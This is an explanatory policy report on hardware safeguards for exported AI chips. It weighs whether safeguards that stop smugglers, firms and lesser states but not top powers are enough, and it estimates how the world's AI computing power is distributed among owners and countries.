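# AI chip safeguards that stop smugglers, firms and lesser states but not the strongest powers: how to judge whether they are enough

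## What chip safeguards are, and the claim to be judged

An AI chip is a processor that data centres use to train or run AI models. Nvidia, the American market leader, makes the best-known ones, including the H100 and the newer B200. A chip safeguard is hardware, firmware (low-level software the maker loads onto a chip) or software on an AI chip that reports on or limits the chip's use after sale. Most proposals come from people who worry about smuggling and want a chip to show where it is or to stop working if it lacks permission to run. A state with a good enough laboratory could probably defeat any design now on offer, so the argument over safeguards is largely about whether protection against everybody else is enough to justify them.

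### Why governments control chips

AI developers have made their models more capable largely by training them with more computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. It also reports that GPT-4 took about a million times as much computing power as the first GPT model in 2018, and that frontier developers typically needed more than 100,000 H100 chips at the time of writing.

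Computing power is also the ingredient that governments can most easily control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that people have to buy from someone. Very few companies supply AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them. As of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips was a data-centre AI chip, so rules about them barely affect ordinary electronics.

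AI chips differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Analysts instead measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. For example, 10,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 equal 25,000 H100e. Frontier-relevant compute means enough AI chips under one operator's control to train a model near the best available, or to run one at large scale. The same chips spread among a thousand unconnected owners would not ordinarily count.

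The US Department of Commerce restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules and extended a licence requirement to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Washington has since loosened some rules and tightened others. It now lets Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. The H200 is one generation behind the Blackwell line, which includes the B200. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. In November the department restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and added licence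 requirements for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

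All of these rules apply at the moment of sale. Afterwards, neither the exporter nor the department has a reliable way of knowing who holds the chip. This allows diversion, in which somebody moves a chip from its approved buyer or place to a forbidden one, usually by smuggling. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool the inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to set up, but officials may need years to expose it.

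### The main safeguards

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. An inspector can do this in person. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key so that another chip cannot answer in its place. This kind of signed proof of a chip's identity and the software it runs is called attestation, and the H100 already supports it. Nvidia is developing its own ping-based checks and will reportedly introduce them on Blackwell chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

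Congress may require something similar. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that pings are one of about four options for this mechanism, that periodic on-site audits would also satisfy the bill, and that the Commerce Department would choose. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

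An operating licence goes further by requiring the chip to have a digital permission to run, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a design in which a security module on the chip checks for a current licence key, much as paid software checks for a product key. In the "offline" variant, the chip uses up its licence as it calculates, so it needs no constant connection. The chip also need not shut down completely when its licence lapses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

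An off-switch is the part of a chip that can stop it from working. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs to work. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The most ambitious idea is to seal a second processor into an enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could monitor everything that goes in and out, and the enclosure would wipe the secret keys if anyone tampered with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the second processor a guarantee processor and the whole arrangement a FlexHEG.

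These proposals are at very different stages of development. Ansari rates a proposal "near-term" if engineers could build it without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Safeguard | Reports or blocks | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Reports, unless the maker ties it to a lock | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
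| Operating licence | Blocks | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to withstand a state with physical access |
| Off-switch | Blocks | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Either, depending on its settings | Requires R&D |

### Reporting and blocking

The middle column matters because a reporting safeguard produces information that somebody then has to act on. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that such a safeguard "cannot physically prevent rule violations", so it must be backed by a threat, such as sanctions or an end to further sales. That should work reasonably well on a reseller with a business to lose. It works badly on some of the people governments fear most, since, as Aarne and Petrie observe, the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to pressure.

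If a smuggler keeps a stolen chip off the internet, a ping-based check gets no reply. That is only a clue, and the chip keeps working, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops working when the licence runs out.

Blocking still depends on reporting, because a licensing authority has to learn that a chip has been diverted before it can refuse to renew the licence. The exception is a chip that runs only when it is close enough to an approved server, since the same mechanism checks its location and locks it. Mistakes are also more harmful with blocking. A false alarm from a location check leads to an unnecessary inspection, whereas a false lock-out shuts down a paying customer's data centre. Foreign buyers will think hard about who has the power to lock their chips.

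### The claim

A tamper-resistant chip is hard to alter. A tamper-evident chip may be easy to alter, but nobody can do so without leaving traces.

The argument for partial protection began with tamper evidence. In January 2024 CNAS wrote that the defences a safeguard needs depend on where the chip is going, and that tamper-evident chips "could be a sufficient level of security" if inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. That passage relies on inspection and does not discuss how much it would cost to break the safeguard. In the same summary, CNAS warned that commercial chips do not generally defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the hardware.

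Ansari put the idea in economic terms in April 2026, arguing that tamper resistance need not be perfect. It has to "make circumvention more expensive than compliance" for companies and well-resourced non-state groups, while an attack by a state with chip-analysis laboratories has to leave evidence that someone can find later. Avellar and Grunewald make the weaker claim that a mechanism can provide significant value "even if it is not impossible to evade", provided it makes evasion more costly.

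The milder version is nearly always true, but it does little to show whether a safeguard is enough. Almost any obstacle adds some cost, and a smuggler with a large enough margin will pay it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that location verification would impose costs on smugglers and generate leads, at a "non-trivial cost" of its own. It adds that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the extra costs might deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable.

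The claim to judge is therefore the stronger one, that a safeguard need not be unbreakable if breaking it costs smugglers, firms and lesser states more than complying with it. A top power is a state that has advanced chip-analysis laboratories and the will to use them on many chips. In practice, the top powers are chiefly the United States and China. Any other state is a lesser state, however rich. Ansari does not treat lesser states as a separate group, so grouping them with smugglers is a further step that needs its own argument.

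For any one actor the claim comes down to an inequality:

B/n + b > v

Here B is the cost of finding a way to break the safeguard, n is the number of chips the actor wants to free, b is the cost of applying the break to each chip (including the risk of getting caught), and v is how much more a freed chip is worth to the actor than the best lawful alternative. If the left side is larger, breaking the safeguard is not worthwhile.

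Some invented figures show how much the cost of a break depends on the number of chips, n. Suppose finding the break costs $10 million, applying it costs $500 a chip, and each freed chip is worth $20,000. An actor with 200 chips would pay $50,500 a chip, so complying is cheaper. An actor with 20,000 chips would pay only $1,000 a chip, so the safeguard fails. Breaking becomes worthwhile at about 513 chips. The cost also depends on the kind of break. A one-off break, once found, works on every chip of a type, so the cost of applying it to each chip, b, is close to zero. An attacker has to repeat a per-chip break on each chip, so b stays high however many chips there are.

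### The opposite standard

Petrie and colleagues want devices that are "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries", with a fully open design that every party can audit. O'Gara and colleagues also call for protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

The reason is that the FlexHEG is meant to let rival governments make promises to one another about AI and check that the other side is keeping them. Each state would have its own chips in its own buildings and every opportunity to attack them. A safeguard that holds against everyone except the two or three strongest governments would be useless for that purpose, because those are the governments making the promises.

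Even so, Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie expect that the first ones may not aim for full international trust, and they list checks on chips exported to untrusted places among the likely early uses. So the two camps are closer on smuggling than their slogans suggest. They disagree about treaties, but only partly, since Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties too, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has broken its nuclear commitments.

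### Enough for which goal

A government that wants to slow a rival cares how many chips the rival gets. If a safeguard keeps half of the smuggled chips out of China, the United States gains something even though the other half arrive. But China is itself a top power, so success depends heavily on whether its laboratories can disable the safeguards on tens of thousands of chips or only on a handful.

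Partial protection seems better suited to keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, criminals or hostile small states, since these are the actors the safeguard is supposed to stop. But this goal leaves less room for leaks. Aarne and Petrie note that escaping limits on AI development would mean tampering with a large number of chips, while smuggling a powerful model out of a protected system might require tampering with only one. A safeguard that holds on 99 chips in 100 does well at limiting development but could fail completely to prevent smuggling.

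Enforcing safety rules on AI developers is the hardest case. The rules have to bind whoever is building the most capable models, and a large share of those developers operate in the United States and China. A government can enforce rules within its own borders through inspectors and courts, with chip safeguards as an aid, but the top powers can't fall back on inspectors or courts to enforce rules on each other.

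So "is it enough?" has no answer until somebody names the goal. Once they have, the judgement takes seven steps:

1. Sort the actors by what they can break, which includes deciding where lesser states belong.
2. Count the computing power that each group holds, in H100e. A safeguard that binds only people with very few chips does little to slow anyone down.
3. Test the location checks, the safeguard nearest to use, against smugglers and dishonest firms.
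4. Work out what a break costs, whether it is one-off or per-chip, and who could get hold of it afterwards.
5. Look for routes that avoid the safeguard altogether, such as renting computing power abroad or buying chips that never had one.
6. Ask whether the actors left free are the dangerous ones.
7. Set the gains against the costs, among them the expense to chipmakers and the resentment of buyers.

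## Sorting the actors by what they can break

In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to get round a safeguard. CNAS notes that this may be a company avoiding a regulation. A list of adversaries for a chip safeguard therefore starts with everyone who would be better off without it, from resellers to governments. For each, the list should record what kind of break they could find or buy, how many chips they would have to use it on, and whether they would mind being noticed.

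Several scales already exist, but they were built for different purposes, so the same actor can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

### Three tiers for AI chips

Ansari sorts the adversaries of AI chip safeguards into three tiers. The lowest tier is commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They would mostly attack the safeguard's logic rather than the silicon. A firm might load altered firmware onto a chip that checks it poorly, disguise a training run so that monitoring software mistakes it for other work, or exploit a bug in the code that checks licences. Existing techniques can deal with this in principle, chiefly chips that refuse to start unless the maker has signed their firmware. The H100 already has a version of this, but its security features are meant to let several cloud customers share a machine safely, and they do not protect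 the processor from someone with physical access to it.

The middle tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in countries that leave them alone. These groups can attack the chip physically with equipment anyone can buy. In a side-channel attack, they measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out a secret key. In a voltage-glitch attack, they briefly disturb the power supply so that the chip skips a check. Ansari expects them to do this to selected chips, not on an industrial scale. As with companies, the aim is to make breaking the safeguard cost more than complying, but that is harder here because the protective circuits take up space. Ansari doubts that the tiny blocks of Petrie's off-switch have room for them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* partly answers this, because its main design stores no secret on the chip for a side-channel attack to reveal.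 An attacker could still try glitching, but would have to do it to thousands of separate circuits.

The top tier is nation states with specialised laboratories. Chipmakers use such laboratories to find out why a chip has failed, but the same equipment can open a chip's package, probe its wiring, and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits material at microscopic scale. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically do this to thousands of chips, and worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would spread to a whole production run. Against this tier, the aim is only to detect an attack afterwards, for example by cutting sample chips open or spotting mismatches in a registry.

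No inspector examines a chip smuggled into China, so signs of tampering on it are useless. Export controls therefore have almost no defence against the actors in Ansari's top tier, unless their attacks are too expensive to repeat.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expresses less confidence on that point. It describes a state that openly breaks a treaty, assigns thousands of technical experts to find flaws, and then sets up a process for disabling the safeguard on many chips. Whether this is feasible depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment the state has, and how much time and money each chip takes. Ansari gives no figures for any of these, so the claim that such attacks do not scale is still a judgement.

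### Scales built for other jobs

Petrie names only two adversaries for the off-switch. The main one is a well-funded non-state group with hardware expertise, "e.g., a clandestine $1B project", that wants to unlock chips secretly and in bulk. The "ambitious" one is a nation state that wants to unlock them in bulk openly. It may help make the chips and secretly know of weaknesses in the cryptography. The off-switch is meant to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Petrie's main adversary belongs in Ansari's middle tier, but it would attack far more chips than the groups Ansari has in mind, which attack a few at a time.

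RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published a five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Its levels of "operational capacity" (OC) describe hacking operations by their staff, time and budget. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

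| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Whose operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders |
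| OC4 | 100 people, a year, with state resources such as legal cover | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states' top priorities |

RAND deliberately combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale, and each level includes everything the levels below it can do. The names of the levels are only examples, so where a name and a definition conflict, the definition applies. That is a good rule for any scale because it stops people from classifying an actor as "criminal" or "state" without asking what the actor can do.

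The OC scale needs care when the target is a chip. Apart from insiders, the attackers it covers start outside the victim's organisation and have to get in, whereas the owner of an AI chip already has it and can take as long as needed. The levels also rate operations rather than actors. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the same state may be an OC5 adversary for one target and an OC4 adversary for another.

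IBM engineers proposed the oldest and simplest of these scales in 1991, and Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn repeated it in *Tamper Resistance* in 1996. Class I attackers are clever outsiders, who may know little about the system and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and often sophisticated tools. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. IBM's classes have one advantage over Ansari's tiers: they include insiders. An engineer who leaves a chip designer to work for a smuggler is a Class II attacker, but has no obvious place in Ansari's tiers.

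Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, instead scores the attack. Evaluators award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs, and a higher total means a harder attack. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it on another device by following written instructions.

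Suppose a team needs five months to find an attack, and a stranger with the instructions can repeat it on another card in an afternoon. For time alone, finding the attack scores 6 points and repeating it scores 3, for a total of 9. If the team instead extracts a master key that every card shares, repetition adds nothing and the total is 6. The scoring therefore distinguishes attacks that must be repeated on each chip from those that need to succeed only once, which the other scales don't do. But it counts only one repetition. At half a day per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take one workbench nearly 14 years, or 50 workbenches 100 days.

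The points also depend on how secret the design is. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives at most 6 points for the time needed to find a smartcard attack and 7 for the expertise, but up to 9 if finding it requires confidential knowledge of the product. A spy who steals the design documents removes those 9 points. A safeguard with an open design, which FlexHEG's proposers want so that rival governments can audit it, doesn't earn them in the first place, so it has to be hard to break in other ways.

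### Skill, money and willingness to be seen

Each of these scales ranks people mainly by one quality, and the choice changes the answer.

Skill decides who can find a break, but it is a poor guide to who can use one, because an expert can write instructions that somebody much less able can follow. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which whoever finds a break shares everything, though it admits that rival criminal groups may not want to share with each other.

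An actor's budget limits how many people it can hire and how many chips it can work on, but it may be far more than the actor could sensibly spend. If Petrie's clandestine project spent its whole $1 billion on unlocking 10,000 chips, it would pay $100,000 a chip, five times the $20,000 gain per chip supposed in the earlier example. Nobody who meant to resell the chips would do that, but a group that wanted them for itself and had no lawful way to get any might. Cost figures can also understate the threat from governments. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates what it costs a state that already has the people and tools. For a top power, the cost of finding a break (B in the inequality) should include only the extra spending.

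CNAS bases its own three categories largely on how willing attackers are to be discovered. As quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, "minimally adversarial" attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. "Covertly adversarial" attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. "Openly adversarial" attackers will spend very large sums and are "indifferent to this being discovered". An attacker's willingness to be discovered can show whether tamper evidence is useful against them, which skill and money cannot. For example, a cloud company that expects an audit will care about a broken seal.

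CNAS's categories treat indifference to leaving evidence of tampering as a trait of heavy spenders. Smugglers don't fit that pattern. They spend little and want to hide the smuggling, but a broken seal doesn't matter to them once the chips are in a warehouse that no inspector knows about. The list therefore needs separate columns for budget and willingness to leave evidence of tampering.

The most useful way to sort actors who might attack chip safeguards is by the kind of break they can find or buy. An actor's budget then roughly limits how many chips it can use that break on, and tamper evidence helps only against actors that want to avoid being seen.

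### Lesser states and companies with a powerful friend

A state can count as a lesser state because it lacks either the laboratories to attack chip safeguards or the will to use them. A rich country with no chip industry would need years to build the laboratories. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that the failure analysis required for chipmaking also provides the means to inspect and modify chips. These two count as lesser states only because they show no sign of wanting to attack their allies' safeguards. If their policy changed, they could become top powers much faster than a rich country without a chip industry could.

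Wealth is also an unreliable guide to what the other actors can break. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million, which few smuggling rings could match.

A lesser state can also pay for capabilities it lacks. Commercial laboratories take chips apart for companies that want to know why a part failed or whether a competitor has copied a patented design. A government could hire one through a front company, or recruit its staff. Either way, it could find a way to break the safeguard much more easily than it could repeat the break on many chips. A laboratory used to studying a few samples would have to work more like a factory to modify 10,000 chips, and the laboratory's own government might notice and object.

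How to class lesser states depends on the kind of break. If a break has to be repeated on every chip, it is reasonable to group them with Ansari's well-resourced non-state groups, since they are not much better off. But a rich lesser state with a hired laboratory is close to a top power when one discovery unlocks every chip of a type. The claim that a safeguard can stop "smugglers, firms and lesser states" is therefore weaker for the states than for the other two, and depends heavily on no such discovery being possible.

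A company that a top power supports raises a similar problem. A Chinese cloud provider on its own has commercial tools, but if the state lends it a laboratory, it can do whatever the laboratory can do. Laboratory time is scarce, though, and a government is more likely to use it for a leading AI developer than for a regional firm that rents chips to game studios. The sensible rule is to ask whether the company's chips serve a state priority. If so, the company should be classed with the state. Otherwise, it should be classed with other companies for per-chip breaks but with the state for one-off breaks, since the government can pass on a finished break with almost no effort.

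### Four actors on two scales

The table places four hypothetical actors on Ansari's tiers and RAND's levels. The first is a server broker with five employees and 200 AI chips to move. The second is an overseas cloud company that lawfully owns 20,000 chips, employs several hundred engineers and wants to serve customers that its export licence excludes. The third is a wealthy state with a good intelligence service and no chip industry. The fourth is a top power's chip laboratory.

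| Actor | Ansari's tier | RAND's level | Would it worry about signs of tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server broker | Commercial | OC1 or OC2 with its own staff; OC3 if it hires help | Not once the chips are hidden |
| Overseas cloud company | Commercial | OC3 in skill, OC4 in money | Yes, if auditors visit |
| Wealthy state, no chip industry | None fits; closest to the middle tier | OC4 | Yes, while it hopes to buy more chips |
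| Top power's laboratory | Nation state | OC4 for routine work, OC5 for a top priority | Only on chips that inspectors can reach |

The broker's two placings are nearly the same. Its staff could not attack a chip themselves, but at $20,000 a chip it stands to gain $4 million, enough to cover an OC3 budget four times over. Whether it could defeat the safeguards therefore depends on whether anyone would sell it a working attack.

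Ansari's scale puts the cloud company in the lowest tier with the broker, where signed firmware should be enough to stop it. On RAND's scale, it has the skills of a serious criminal group, and at $20,000 a chip it has $400 million at stake. It also possesses the chips lawfully, so its engineers could try voltage glitching in its own workshop. The risk of exposure holds it back, because many employees would know about the scheme and the company has customers, a licence and a reputation to lose. Ansari's placing reflects what such firms would probably risk, and RAND's reflects what they could do. Designers should prepare for what firms could do, and use audits to keep firms unwilling to risk it.

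The wealthy state is the hardest to place. Ansari defines the top tier by access to chip laboratories, which this state lacks, and the middle tier by being non-state, which it isn't. It fits easily into RAND's OC4, because an OC4 operation draws on hackers, human spies and legal cover. Those would help more with theft than with editing a circuit. Petrie warns that anyone who steals the private keys that authorise chips could issue unlimited valid licences and bypass the off-switch. A state with good spies and no chip laboratory could therefore defeat a licensing scheme without opening a chip, and a list based only on chip-analysis skill would miss this threat. To counter it, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

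The top power's laboratory is the strongest of the four on every scale. RAND adds that much depends on whether the government regards AI chips as one of its few top priorities. In December 2026, it is safer to assume that both Washington and Beijing do.

### Two ways to misuse a scale

O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as making tampering impossible "within the capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor", so even this strict term depends on which adversaries are considered relevant. Critics who dismiss a safeguard because China could break it and officials who trust one because it has a certificate both fail to specify which adversaries it needs to stop. ENISA says that testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months. An OC3 group of ten people working for three months would put in ten times as much. Evaluators can allow for longer attacks if they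 have measurements to justify it, but a certificate can't show that a chip would survive years of work in a state laboratory.

Adversaries can move up a tier as attack tools become cheaper and better. O'Gara and colleagues report that focused ion beams and the electron microscopes used to image chips are getting cheaper, and that machine learning has helped side-channel attacks beat established defences. But circuit features keep shrinking, which helps defenders. Petrie notes that those on current AI chips are already too small for the most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely. Even so, an attack that needs a state laboratory today may need only a well-equipped university a few years from now.

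New safeguards will also take a long time to spread. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites a further four years for widespread deployment. A chipmaker that started in 2026 could still be relying on that year's list of adversaries in 2034, so it should sort actors by what they are likely to be able to break by then.

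Updates can fix some weaknesses after chips are sold. GlobalPlatform contrasts smartcards, which often cannot receive updates, with connected devices, whose makers regularly patch them. A smuggled AI chip that stays offline would also miss updates. The security module that CNAS proposed would address this by preventing a chip with outdated firmware from running. This could force smugglers to install the patch that removes the weakness before they can use the chip, provided the flaw is in the firmware and not in the module itself or the silicon.

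## Counting the computing power each group holds

Sorting actors by which safeguards they can break doesn't show how much AI each could build or run. According to the best public estimates, eight American companies hold nearly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power and about a tenth is in China. Smugglers probably brought in about a third of China's share. Everyone else has the remaining eighth, which nobody has counted properly.

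### How the world count works

Most of these figures are based on *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's computing power from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the five largest designers of AI chips. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable. Epoch AI estimates them from the company's reported revenue and the average price of its chips, then checks the result against the shipment totals Nvidia has disclosed.

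A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is the most 8-bit calculations it can do in a second divided by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. (8-bit numbers are a low-precision format widely used in AI.) A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the seventh generation of Google's own chip, the TPU, as about 2.3. The older A100 counts as about 0.3, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to stay within US export rules, as only 0.15.

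The chips sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100e when added up this way. Fewer were running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two.

The count leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves and those of the smaller Chinese chipmakers, and it doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. H100e is a fair measure of a country's capacity to train models, but it probably understates how many users China can serve. An H20 has little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it may serve a finished model to users better than an H100 does, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. China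 bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100e.

The next step is to divide the chips among owners. Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch AI then adjusts these shares to fit the other evidence. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have implied that Meta spent a smaller part of its investment on Nvidia's chips while that investment was growing rapidly, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Large buyers also pay 5% to 10% less than others, so the model gives them 3% to 6% more chips for their money than the average price would imply. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean that the estimated ownership shares depend heavily on judgement.

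Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Among other American companies, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had about 852,000 H100e. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000, and Tesla reported 120,000.

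### Owner, user and location

A chip can be owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. ChinaTalk's count of the computing power that China can reach includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the Chinese company ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

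Whether possession, location or use of a chip matters most depends on what a government wants to know. Possession determines who could physically tamper with the chip, since tampering requires access to it. Location determines whose inspectors can check it. A customer who rents the chip over the internet can neither physically tamper with it nor inspect it, but ends up with the model, so use matters most to anyone worried about what people will do with AI.

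Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers were using in December 2025. The median estimate was highest for OpenAI, at 1.74 million H100e, and the researchers think there is a 90% chance that the true figure was between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. The medians for the others, with 90% ranges in parentheses, were 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (1.01 million to 2.55 million), 1.19 million for Anthropic (0.84 million to 1.72 million), 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs (0.61 million to 1.64 million) and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (0.55 million to 0.70 million).

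The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time and the power each type draws. It allows a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, which would imply fewer chips. As a check, the researchers also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100 equivalents, very close to the main estimate.

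The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo might explain the gap. The computing power of Google's and Meta's AI laboratories is hard to estimate because they share chips with other parts of the business. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud division, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

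The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the operating total if installation takes one quarter and about half if it takes two. So at least half of the world's working AI chips were probably used for something other than training and running the leading models.

### Enough chips in one place

O'Gara and colleagues' figure of 100,000 H100s is a reasonable threshold for frontier-relevant compute at the end of 2025, but it is already out of date. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 80,000 H100e then to about 300,000 in June 2025. By March 2026, one campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000.

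All eight of the American owners above pass 100,000, though Tesla only just does. China as a whole passes it many times over, but Epoch AI doesn't break the country's total down by company, so the total doesn't show how many Chinese operators pass it. One indication is the size of the site Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

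### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 11%

Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Their chips were equivalent to about 1.16 million Nvidia H100s, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to a New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. This total covers chips that Nvidia and AMD sold lawfully to companies in mainland China, and Huawei's chips. It leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese customers are not the same as the Chinese government, though the government may be able to use some of these chips.

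Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China about 11% of the world total. It uses the same Epoch AI ownership data but measures the chips by the electricity they draw. Chinese chips use more power for the same calculation, so counting in gigawatts makes China's share look bigger. If China has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the H100e, its chips draw about 2.3 times as much electricity per H100e as the world average. Europe 2031 acknowledges this and uses gigawatts because governments need to plan their electricity grids. H100e better measures how much AI a country can build, so the rest of this count uses it.

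In October 2026 Epoch AI made a third estimate, using customs records to work out where AI chips had ended up since 2022, whoever owned them. It found 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ownership count gives China a similar share once it includes the missing chips. Smuggled chips add about 0.66 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's figures imply another 0.2 million from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Together with the official 1.16 million, this is about 2 million H100e, or a tenth of the world's 20 million. The two counts differ in dates and coverage, so some of this agreement may be luck.

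ChinaTalk added up all the computing power Chinese companies could use, in China or abroad. Its total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The largest part, about 1 million, is rented abroad. A colleague independently estimated how much computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total.

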